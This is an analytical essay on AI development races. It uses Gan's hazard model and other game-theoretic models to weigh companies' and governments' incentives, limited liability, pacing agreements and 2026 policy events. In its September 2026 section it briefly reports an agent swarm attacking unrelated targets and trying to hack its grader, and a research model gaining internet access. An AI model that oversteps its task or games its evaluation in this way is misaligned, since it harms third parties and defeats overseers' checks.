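A company goes faster than the joint pace because speed improves its chance of commercial leadership and because it bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both incentives in today's industry, where a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and many harms from AI fall on people outside the company responsible. In Gan's model, the rest of the danger falls on the rival companies.

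### What a month of delay is worth

Three companies go through the period of development that Gan's hazard equation describes. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers.

Each of the three companies ends up worth 4 if it wins the contest for leadership and 1 if it loses, but all three are worth nothing if any of them causes a catastrophe. Arriving early raises a company's chance of winning, from a third when all three are level to 55 per cent when it is a year ahead of both rivals.

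When the companies race, each spends 50 per cent of its computing power on capability research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Suppose one company slows down just enough to finish a month later. That leaves more time for safety research on its systems, which are the source of a third of the danger. The company is then more likely to survive, which raises its expected value by about 2.75 per cent. But receiving its earnings a month later lowers that value by 0.25 per cent, at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. Its chance of winning also drops from 33.3 to 31.7 per cent, which lowers its expected value by another 2.5 per cent. The gain and the losses cancel out, so the company has no reason to slow down.

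If all three companies arrived a month later, the benefit to each would be three times as large, at 8.3 per cent. No company's chance of winning would change, so each would lose only the 0.25 per cent from waiting. Gan calls the benefit of a joint delay the *value of a month* and measures it as a fall in cumulative hazard. A fall of 8.3 per cent (0.083) lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent.

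The lowest value of a month at which a delay is worthwhile is the *hurdle*. For companies that decide together, the hurdle is just the monthly discount rate, *r*. For *N* companies that decide separately, it is

*N* × *r* + (*N* − 1) × *κ* × *π*,

where *κ* is the rate at which a company's odds against a rival grow with each month of head start, and *π* is the prize as a share of the industry's total value. Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent, *κ* at 7.5 per cent and *π* at one half, so the racing hurdle is 8.3 per cent, about 33 times the joint one. The gap between the two hurdles is 8 percentage points. Bearing only a third of the added danger accounts for 0.5 points of it, and the contest accounts for 7.5.

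A common rule would make all three companies use the research share that maximises their total value. As they slow down, less danger remains for further delay to remove, so the value of each extra month falls. It reaches 0.25 per cent only when they spend 0.06 per cent of their computing power on capability research. The period then lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6 per cent. This cut less than quadruples the time because computing power keeps doubling every six months and research has diminishing returns. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 per cent adds only about four months.

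### How much of the race comes from the contest

Gan removes the two forces one at a time. To remove the contest, Gan has a lottery decide who wins the prize, though the companies still compete. To remove the other force, Gan makes each company count all the danger its own research adds.

| | Hurdle | Research share | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
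| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each company counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Neither force (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, or 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing it after companies already count all the danger they add lowers the chance by only 27 points, or 39 per cent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 per cent of the gap.

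The order of removing the two forces matters because their effects multiply. A racing company loses 2.75 per cent of its expected value by delaying a month. Since it counts only a third of the joint benefit of delay, that benefit must reach 8.3 per cent before the company will wait. Removing either force therefore also removes much of the other's effect.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, competition among companies explains 69 per cent of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20 per cent when Gan removes it second. The average is 44 per cent, so the larger cause is now that each company bears only part of the danger.

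Gan assumes that the companies race at a research share of 50 per cent and calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so, so these percentages don't measure how fierce competition between AI companies really is. When the risk is 75 per cent, a month of delay is so valuable that only a strong contest could stop the companies from taking it. When the risk is 25 per cent, a month is worth only 1.7 per cent, so a weaker contest is enough. Discounting and the uncounted danger account for 0.75 points of that 1.7 per cent, which leaves about 1 point for the contest.

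### Where the model doesn't fit

Gan assumes the size of the prize and the discount rate, as well as the research share and the illustrative 18 months and 75 per cent. The size of the prize strongly affects the results. If it were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, and a head start affected the odds as before, racing companies would spend 8.4 per cent of their computing power on research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 per cent.

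The 69-month figure also depends on the companies losing little by waiting. The model ignores what they earn from customers during the period, so a better product brings in nothing until the end. Its discount rate of 3 per cent a year is also low for a company. At 9 per cent, the same formulas give a common rule that lasts 55 months and has a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe.

If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no contest, however strong or weak, would make companies race at 50 per cent. The danger is then concentrated in so little time that going faster removes a lot of exposure to it, and a company whose rivals choose 50 per cent does better by either almost stopping or racing as fast as possible. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project have medians of 9 to 18 months for this period, so part of the likely range falls below that threshold. If Gan instead keeps the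 strength of the contest fixed, companies facing a 9- or 12-month period spend all the computing power they can on research.

The fit also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because discounting and the uncounted danger are then enough on their own to push companies past 50 per cent. The median answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers were all below 12 per cent, though they were estimates of total risk rather than risk at full speed.

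### Does another competitor make the race worse?

In Gan's baseline, two companies use 11 per cent of their computing power for research and have a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. With three companies, those figures rise to 50 and 75 per cent. With four or five, they rise to 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and 81 per cent. Each new company is another rival to take the prize from, and as companies are added, each company takes into account a smaller share of the danger.

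That calculation holds the industry's total danger constant as more companies do the same research. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the racing hurdle is highest with three companies and falls to 7.5 per cent with five. Each company then slows down a little, but the larger number of dangerous systems still raises the total risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their model, companies have limited resources, so whatever they use for speed isn't available for safety. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

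Companies still race above the critical number of competitors, where reaching AGI first has a negative expected value, because losing to a rival is worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, and that a catastrophe is worth −10 to every company. If two companies compete and their AGI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, reaching it first has an expected value of 4. If five compete and corner-cutting raises that chance to 60 per cent, the expected value falls to −2. Five is above the critical number, which is crossed in this example when the chance of catastrophe passes 50 per cent. But losing to an equally careless rival has an expected value of −6, so each of the five would still rather win.

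The critical number also determines whether giving each company more resources is a good idea. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. With few companies, they can also make it safer, because developers can spend more on both safety and speed. Above the critical number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda as suggesting that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain.

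One of the three economists had earlier found the opposite effect, that adding players can make catastrophe less likely. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models players who choose how loosely to restrain a technology. Looser restraint makes the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point the technology destroys everyone. In one example, the loss from a catastrophe is ten times the value of the prize, and a technology that is twice as powerful has eight times the odds of winning. By Polborn's formulas, the safest equilibrium has a 6.7 per cent chance of catastrophe with two players, 6.1 per cent with three and about 4.5 per cent with five.

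In Polborn's model, the risk depends only on the least restrained technology. A player that goes beyond the others suffers the full increase in risk, however many rivals it has, because "dead is dead". Meanwhile, a small increase in power is less likely to win the contest when there are more players to beat. In Gan's baseline, by contrast, each new company reduces how much of the danger the others take into account. So another competitor is more likely to make a race worse when every developer adds its own danger than when one reckless developer sets the danger for everybody. Polborn's result also describes only the best case, because the model always has another equilibrium in which every player is as reckless as possible.

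Competition can improve safety when customers bear the cost of accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes businesses that build on an AI model and bear costs when it is unsafe. It finds that competition between those businesses generally increases investment in safety. But the analysis excludes catastrophic risks. Customers have much less reason to pay a supplier to prevent these, because most of the harm would fall on others.

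### Open research and restraint by one company

Both forces disappear in Gan's model if every company publishes its capability research immediately. No company can get ahead, so there is no contest. Each company's research also speeds up all the others, so each company takes into account all the danger its research adds. The companies then slow to the same pace as they would under a common rule, without being ordered to.

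Openness in practice would achieve less. If companies published their findings four months late, each could use its own discoveries before its rivals did, which would raise its odds against each rival by about 35 per cent. Companies could also keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. The model treats only loss of control as a catastrophe, so it leaves out the danger that someone might misuse published methods. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing how capable a system is could increase or reduce danger, but revealing capability is different from publishing research.

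A company can't reduce the risk of catastrophe much by slowing down alone. If one of Gan's three companies adopts the research share set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound all three.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, when a company credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A cautious public AGI project could have the same effect. Gan finds that the response depends on the number of companies and the size of the prize. When one company slows down, its rivals become more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down, but an extra month's lead may also improve their chances more than before, which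 is a reason to speed up. With two companies, a small slowdown by one always makes the other slow down. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times what a losing company is worth. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

A company in either model has little reason to keep a voluntary promise to slow down, since it could gain by speeding up again. That may explain why the heads of AI companies ask for regulation while investing heavily in the race. Bueno de Mesquita suggests they may want common rules because these would relieve the pressure on all of them to cut corners.

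Rules that cover only safety work, like those in the White House accord, still leave companies under pressure to go faster. If every company in Gan's model had to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, racing companies would raise the share they use for research from 50 to 75 per cent, because safer systems make delay less valuable. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent. If the companies also had to follow a common rule on research, it would fall to about 4 per cent.

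### If the prize or the danger grows

In Gan's model, how fast companies move depends on how much more a winner gets than a loser, relative to what both stand to lose in a catastrophe. The size of the prize in dollars doesn't matter by itself. If winners and losers both became ten times as valuable, companies would move at the same speed, because a catastrophe would also take ten times as much from them.

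The table shows what Gan's formulas imply when that prize triples, when the hazard doubles at every level of capability, and when both happen. The value of a losing company and the effect of a head start stay the same.

| Prize | Hazard at each level | Research share | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Tripled | Unchanged | 95% (the limit) | 15 months | 81% |
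| Unchanged | Doubled | 7% | 30 months | 71% |
| Tripled | Doubled | 17% | 24 months | 84% |

In this model, companies race harder when only the prize grows, until they have no more computing power to move into research. If only the danger grows, they slow down a great deal and offset almost all of the added risk, so the chance of catastrophe hardly changes. It would have risen to 94 per cent had they stayed at full speed.

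In Polborn's example, if the technology becomes riskier at every level of restraint, two players tighten their restraint just enough to keep the chance of catastrophe at 6.7 per cent. They take less risk only if the catastrophe becomes worse. Doubling the loss lowers the chance to 3.5 per cent, while doubling the prize raises it to 12 per cent. The players also take more risk when a small advantage in power does more to decide who wins. If being 10 per cent more powerful multiplied a player's odds of winning by 17, rather than by 1.3 as in the example, two players would accept a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe even if it were ten times as bad as the prize is good.

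In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a larger prize raises the critical number of companies and a worse catastrophe lowers it, at least before companies adjust their spending. In the invented example, if a safe AGI became worth 30 to the winner instead of 10, winning a race between five companies would have a positive expected value. If instead each company lost 30 in a catastrophe, winning would have a negative expected value even with only two companies. But a larger prize would also draw resources away from safety, which could make the expected value of winning negative again. And if growing danger lowered the critical number below the number of companies in an industry, extra computing power that had been making AGI safer would start to make it more dangerous.

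Greater danger can end a race if companies can wait and test. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two companies that can deploy an AI system now or test it first. Deploying early wins a larger share of the market, and a company can withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe. The larger the first-mover advantage, the more likely both are to deploy too soon. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the companies stop rushing, and each would rather let the other deploy first and find out what goes wrong. When the chance is high enough, neither deploys early, which is also what they would choose if they decided together.

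Companies are more likely to rush when their systems are similar. If a rival's system is probably unsafe when a company's own is safe, the rival may never enter the market, and the company gains little by being first. Companies that build their models in much the same way can expect their rivals to succeed whenever they do, so they have more to gain by being first. The reassuring finding that enough danger stops premature deployment depends on companies being able to withdraw an unsafe system and on having informative tests. Neither would help much against a system that escaped its developer's control before deployment.

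## Where companies' stakes and governments' stakes differ

The companies in Gan's model can lose only what they are worth. A government is responsible for its whole population, so it has far more to lose than a company in a catastrophe, but it may also have more to lose by coming second in the race.

### What each of them counts

| | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain from coming first** | Revenue, a higher valuation, influence | Tax revenue, economic growth, security |
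| **Loss from coming second** | Customers and investors, perhaps bankruptcy | Some income, or subordination to a rival state |
| **Most it can lose in a catastrophe** | Its assets | The lives of its population |
| **Harm it has little reason to count** | Most harm to outsiders | Most harm to foreigners |

The potential commercial gains are already enormous. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned potential investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

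If racing adds one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies, the expected loss to shareholders of a $2 trillion company is $20 billion. The expected loss to the United States, at $10 million a life, is $34 trillion, or 1,700 times as much.

Even the larger figure leaves out about 96 per cent of humanity. In the earlier example, a first-mover advantage of $100 trillion justified an added extinction risk of up to about 0.6 per cent when the government counted only its own citizens. If it valued foreigners' lives equally, the limit would be about 0.02 per cent. It would probably be even lower, because the government would also subtract foreigners' losses from the value of winning.

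Executives and shareholders would also die if humanity went extinct, so they have a personal reason for caution that doesn't appear in a company's accounts. That reason is weaker for a disaster that would kill other people but not them.

### Limited liability

Under *limited liability*, shareholders can't lose more than they have invested. If a company owes more in damages than it can pay, it goes bankrupt and its victims bear the rest of the loss. A project can therefore be attractive to shareholders even if it is ruinous for the public.

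A hypothetical company has $100 billion in assets and no debts. It is considering a project with a 90 per cent chance of earning $50 billion and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that does $2 trillion of harm to other people. After a disaster, the company would hand everything it owns to the victims and close. The table shows the results in billions of dollars.

| | Success (90%) | Disaster (10%) | Expected result |
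|---|---|---|---|
| **Shareholders** | +50 | −100 | +35 |
| **Everyone else** | 0 | −1,900 | −190 |
| **Total** | +50 | −2,000 | −155 |

The shareholders would accept any risk of disaster below 33 per cent. For everyone combined, the project is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 2.4 per cent.

If more capable AI raises the harm from $2 trillion to $20 trillion, the shareholders still expect to gain $35 billion, because the smaller disaster would already have taken everything they had. If the project's earnings double instead, their expected gain rises to $80 billion. Higher potential earnings therefore give a company's shareholders more reason to go ahead, even if the potential harm also grows, once a disaster is already bad enough to bankrupt the company.

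A richer company has more to lose, so rising valuations could make AI companies more careful. If the company in the example were worth $1 trillion, its shareholders would lose $55 billion on average from the original project and would turn it down. Debt has the opposite effect. If the company owed lenders $80 billion of its $100 billion, the shareholders would have only $20 billion at stake and would accept a risk of up to 71 per cent.

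AI companies have committed to spend very large sums. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing of 2 November that it had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. If revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, the company would take in $895 billion within two years.

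These commitments aren't the same as debt, and they fall due over time. But Anthropic can probably meet them only if it keeps growing fast, so it has reason to fear any slowdown that would hurt sales. Pacing needn't hurt sales much, though, because a company that takes chips away from capability research can use them to serve customers. Gan expects a common rule on research to have this effect. The companies with the most to fear from pacing are those that need their next model to win customers back.

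Limited liability also matters less for extinction than for smaller disasters, since no victims would be left to sue. For smaller disasters, Amodei wants to keep existing liability law but thinks it isn't enough without regulation. Mowshowitz quotes this passage and agrees with it.

### When a government has more reason to race

When governments are competing for wealth, it is fair to conclude from the comparison so far that companies are reckless and that governments should restrain them. That conclusion changes when governments fear subordination.

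In Gan's baseline, a company that wins is worth four times as much as one that loses. If racing raised a company's chance of winning from 33 to 53 per cent, it would break even at an added catastrophe risk of 23 per cent. For a government whose chance rose by the same 20 percentage points, the break-even risk calculated earlier was 0.6 per cent if defeat cost it only wealth, and about 29 per cent if foreign control was as bad as the death of all its citizens. A government that saw defeat in the second way could therefore accept more risk than a company that cared only about money.

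Few governments would rate the harm of foreign control that high. But a government can race harder than the companies it regulates without believing that catastrophe is unlikely or caring little about its citizens.

### September 2026

Events in the autumn of 2026 didn't fit the simple story either. On 18 August, OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei published his proposal to pace frontier AI development.

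His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but he feared what a more capable swarm with the same faults could do. Anthropic and other companies had had similar, less serious incidents.

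The plan had three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever others did. Amodei thought the second would need government help, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. He wasn't proposing to halt training. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. But he thought an extra year or two of safety research now could greatly reduce the risk.

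Other company heads supported him within a day, and by 14 September the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) was assessing new commitments from the leaders of OpenAI and other companies. Trump was less receptive, warning that regulation would help China and writing on social media that "We are leading China, and all others", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

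Critics suspected that the companies were protecting themselves. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, saw a commercial motive, noting that a multibillion-dollar race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Amodei acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, which means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to control. A speed limit could make it harder for newcomers to overtake the leaders, and strict safety rules could cost a small company proportionally more than a large one.

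In Gan's model, too, companies could want a slowdown purely for profit. By its formulas, replacing racing with a common rule more than triples the three companies' combined expected value if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and raises it by about a fifth if the chance is 25 per cent. This profit motive is a good reason to check how companies design the rules, but it doesn't show that slowing down wouldn't make anyone safer.

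OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October and now trains its frontier models without live internet access, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pause shows that a company can stop while its rivals continue. But it lasted only 11 days and followed a failure that could have harmed OpenAI directly, so it is weak evidence that a company would give up months of progress to reduce a danger it shares with everyone.

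Trump and Xi met in Washington that week. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes no major breakthroughs. The agreement contained no commitment to slow down. It might help the two governments manage an accident, and perhaps make harder questions easier to discuss later.

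On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

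The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Sam Altman, however, said that day that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, as Basu notes.

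The companies' actions have been more modest than their leaders' words. In November, for example, Anthropic said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Delaying one pretraining run (the first long stage of training a model) by six weeks would push automation back by only two or three days.

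### What the accord leaves out

The accord's internal controls are meant to cover dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. The accord leaves open whether its requirements should later become law. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies have until 31 December to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027.

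Neither deadline concerns how fast companies develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company can still choose how much computing power to use for capability research and still gains as much from going faster. Making the accord compulsory wouldn't change that.

The audits could still reduce the danger. Suppose they made safety research in Gan's model 25 per cent more productive. If the companies kept racing at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But they would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent of their computing power, so the chance would fall only to 66 per cent. The faster race also cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain from larger improvements.

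Gan's conclusion depends on treating the accord as changing only safety work. The model leaves out independent board committees, which could slow a company down by refusing to approve a dangerous training run. Auditors might also find problems that embarrass a company into waiting. But the accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so the pressure to wait may be weak. Gan's conclusion is probably right unless boards or regulators use the audits to stop a company from going ahead.

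### Governments that restrain and governments that push

A government can bind companies when it wants to. In June 2026, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Mythos had raised fears about hacking. In August, the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models, but did not publish it. The think tank argues that such a programme isn't really voluntary if the government punishes companies that refuse its requests.

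The same administration has also pushed companies to go faster. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* said the private sector must be free of "bureaucratic red tape" for the United States to keep its global lead. The two policies are consistent if the government's main concern is national security. It would then restrict a model that could help hackers attack the country, and also encourage companies to build better models before a rival does.

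Companies use the foreign rival as an argument. Anthropic has written that democracies must lead in developing AI and should mainly avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. In his November essay, Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The argument may be sincere, but it also helps companies win support for chip controls and makes restraint look dangerous to politicians who might otherwise require it. When a government repeats the argument, companies have another reason to expect that nobody will make them slow down.

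A foreign rival limits what a government can achieve at home. In Gan's model, a common rule for three companies extends development from 18 to 69 months. A foreign rival that was seven months behind and also took 18 months would finish 44 months before them. Even a rule that delayed the companies by only 12 months would let the rival finish five months ahead, unless the rival relied heavily on copying their work. A government acting alone can therefore end the race between companies only if it gives up the race between states or sets a rule much weaker than the companies' own interests would justify.

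Competition law is another obstacle that only governments can remove. Gan notes that even the regular meetings the accord's signatories will hold to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and an agreement between rivals to slow their research would raise more of them. A government that wanted slower development could make such an agreement legal and check that every company kept it, but a government that wanted to win the race might prefer to leave the companies competing.

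Lifland would give the government power to block the training of AI models as well as their release. He expects such decisions to be contentious, because nobody can yet measure the risks well, but thinks government control is better than trusting companies to weigh the public interest against their own. How well it worked would depend on whether officials feared an accident more than losing the race.

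### What Washington and Beijing want

Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins". American companies are trying to build the most capable models, using the best chips and a rapidly growing number of data centres. China puts more effort into getting its cheaper, open models adopted around the world, according to the first of the two ABC News reports.

*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

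If these statements reflect what each government wants, China has less to gain from being first. A country that wants its factories and offices to use AI widely can do well with models that are seven months old. It would also have more reason to accept a slowdown than a country that sees AI only as a race to win or lose.

There are good reasons for doubt. American restrictions prevent China from buying the most advanced chips, so a strategy built on cheap models and wide adoption may be its best available option rather than its preference. Any country that is behind also benefits when the leader slows down, so it gives up little by calling for caution. The American position isn't fixed, either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open models to counter China's.

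Each government also thinks the other is acting in bad faith. The United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, and China has accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to create a monopoly. When Amodei published his September essay, China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called his approach a Cold War playbook.

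The Chinese complaint reflects a real tension in Amodei's plan, under which the United States would keep advanced chips from China and also cooperate with it on pacing. Chip controls lengthen the American lead, which gives American companies more room to slow down without being overtaken. But they make it harder for China to catch up, and Salib doubts that China would accept permanent second place.

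## What each ordering means for agreements

An agreement between the United States and China would have to settle who keeps the lead in AI and how fast each side may develop it. How long the agreement lasted would depend on how the stakes changed after it was signed. In the game that Abraham and colleagues built for RAND, the stakes are *g*, a country's expected gain from racing, and *c*, the harm both countries would share in a catastrophe.

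| | Easiest to reach | Easiest to keep | If it comes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prize grows faster** | Early | Early | Each side gains by breaking it |
| **Danger is ahead and grows faster** | Late | Late | Catastrophe may come first |
| **Prize leads, then danger overtakes it** | Late | After the danger overtakes | The systems may be too dangerous for a pause to help |

When the prize grows faster than the catastrophe stakes, a pacing agreement may hold without penalties for only a limited time. In the earlier example where *g* doubled every year and *c* every two years, mutual pacing was in both countries' interest for about 14 months. After that, the agreement needs penalties. A penalty of 20 on a lone racer would be enough after two years, but it would have to reach 75 after three years and 200 after four.

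When the catastrophe stakes already exceed the racing stakes and are growing faster, restraint becomes easier over time. If *g* starts at 20 and doubles every two years, while *c* starts at 30 and doubles every year, the confidence each country needs in the other falls from 67 to 47 per cent in the first year. But the countries spend each year of delay racing with increasingly dangerous systems.

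If *c* starts at 10 instead, the danger overtakes the prize after two years, so a penalty on racing would be needed only until then. The countries might manage without one, because each can threaten to race from then on if the other races first. Suppose AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year. Ignoring what the countries earn before it arrives, racing alone in the first year brings an expected gain of 2. If the rival carries out its threat, the added loss from catastrophe in the second year alone is 3.2. The threat is credible because mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after the danger has overtaken the prize.

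### Arguing over the terms

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models how two states reach an agreement and then whether they keep it. Each state first holds out for the terms it prefers, and the delay hurts both until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that cheats gains until the other notices. In negotiating a deal on AI, the states might argue over whether to preserve the leader's current advantage or let the other state catch up.

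Political scientists had mostly thought that states cooperate more easily when they care more about the future, because the threat of retaliation then deters cheating. Fearon accepts this but shows that caring more about the future also prolongs the bargaining. A state that expects to live with the terms for decades gains more from good ones and loses less by waiting for them.

For two equally powerful states, if the better terms give one side the whole benefit of cooperation, his formulas reduce to

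average wait for an agreement = *s* / (2*mr*)

longest undetected cheating it can survive = ln(1 + *m*/*a*) / *r*

Here *s* is the yearly value of getting the better terms, *m* is each state's yearly loss from having no agreement, *a* is the yearly gain from cheating, *r* is the discount rate and ln is the natural logarithm. The top row of the table uses values from one of Fearon's examples for *s* (1), *m* (5) and *r* (10 per cent). The value of *a* (10) is invented.

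| | Average wait | Longest undetected cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting values** | 12 months | 4.1 years |
| **Prize doubles (*s* and *a*)** | 24 months | 2.2 years |
| **Danger doubles (*m*)** | 6 months | 6.9 years |
| **Both double** | 12 months | 4.1 years |
| **Discount rate halves** | 24 months | 8.1 years |

A growing prize makes an agreement harder to reach and to keep. Growing danger makes both easier, but only to the extent that an agreement would remove the danger. More patient states find an agreement harder to reach but easier to keep. The results about reaching an agreement come from the model's slowest equilibrium, and in other equilibria one state may give in at once.

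A state that expects to get stronger has another reason to hold out. In June 1955, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy couldn't keep up with American military production forever, and that the United States shouldn't give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. Fearon concludes that the early arms race continued largely because each side was waiting for better terms. An American official who expected the country's lead in AI to grow could make a similar argument today.

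Fearon also finds that states settle sooner when an agreement will matter for less time. A two-year pact on AI should therefore be easier to sign than a permanent one. But each renewal would reopen the argument over terms, and the threat of retaliation deters cheating less when the agreement is about to end.

### Promises from the side that is getting stronger

Even if two states find terms they both like, one of them may soon be strong enough to demand better ones. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows how this can lead to war between states that know everything about each other.

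Suppose two patient states, A and B, share a yearly benefit. Either can fight for all of it, but a war would destroy 20 per cent of its value. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 per cent from fighting. Suppose also that A's chance of winning will rise to 80 per cent next year. A could then insist on 64 per cent, which is what it would expect from a war, and leave B with 36. B would do better to fight now, when it can expect 40. An equal split would suit both states better than war, but A can't credibly promise one, because next year it would have no reason to keep its promise.

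In this example, war breaks out if A's chance of winning rises by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the benefit that war destroys. The threshold is 11 percentage points when war destroys 10 per cent of the benefit, 25 points when it destroys 20 per cent, and 67 points when it destroys 40 per cent.

Whether peace holds also depends on how quickly one state's chance of winning rises. Suppose the states discount the future by about 5 per cent a year. If A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 per cent in one year, B can expect at most 39 per cent of the total benefit from peace, slightly less than it would get by fighting. If the same rise takes ten years, A can let B have nearly all of the benefit in the meantime, so B can expect up to 60 per cent and peace is better for both.

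An intelligence explosion would be a large, fast shift of this kind. The leader might promise to share its medicines or its influence afterwards, but the follower would have little reason to believe it. If the follower still had a realistic chance of winning, or of damaging the leader's data centres, it would be most tempted to act just before the shift. Growing danger would help keep the peace only if it made the conflict itself more destructive, and would make no difference if it were just as great under an agreement.

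Concessions can also shift power. The Golan Heights, which Israel and Syria have fought over, give a military advantage to whoever holds them, so a state that gives up such land may face further demands. A country that received a large stock of advanced chips could likewise soon bargain from a stronger position. Powell finds that agreements can survive concessions that shift power gradually, but may fail if power shifts suddenly. Delivering chips in instalments would therefore be safer than delivering them all at once.

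### Making the racer pay

Sharing the prize lowers *g* on one side of the condition for restraint, while a penalty adds to the cost of racing on the other. Unlike *c*, a penalty can deter a country whose rival is already racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates how large the penalty and the shared portion of the prize would each have to be.

In Tan's model, deploying AGI costs *K*. The AGI is worth *V* if it is safe, which has probability *p*, and otherwise costs each player *D*. A planner who cared about both players would deploy only when

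*V* > (*K* + 2(1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

With *K* at 1, *p* at one half and *D* at 10, the planner would wait until the prize reached 22, but competing players would deploy at a prize of only 2 if the loser got nothing.

Now suppose a regulator makes the leader pay *L* if its AGI turns out to be unsafe. Leading then becomes better than following when

*V* > (*K* + (1 − *p*)*L*) / *p*.

This matches the planner's condition when *L* is 2*D*, or 20 in the example. The factor is two because a leader that counts only its own loss ignores the equal loss to its rival.

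By the model's own formulas, this penalty moves the suicide region, the range of prizes for which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan says the penalty eliminates the region, but players now deploy at a loss when the prize is between 22 and 32, instead of between 2 and 12. This is no longer wasteful overall, because the penalty goes to someone else, but the players still race when they expect to lose.

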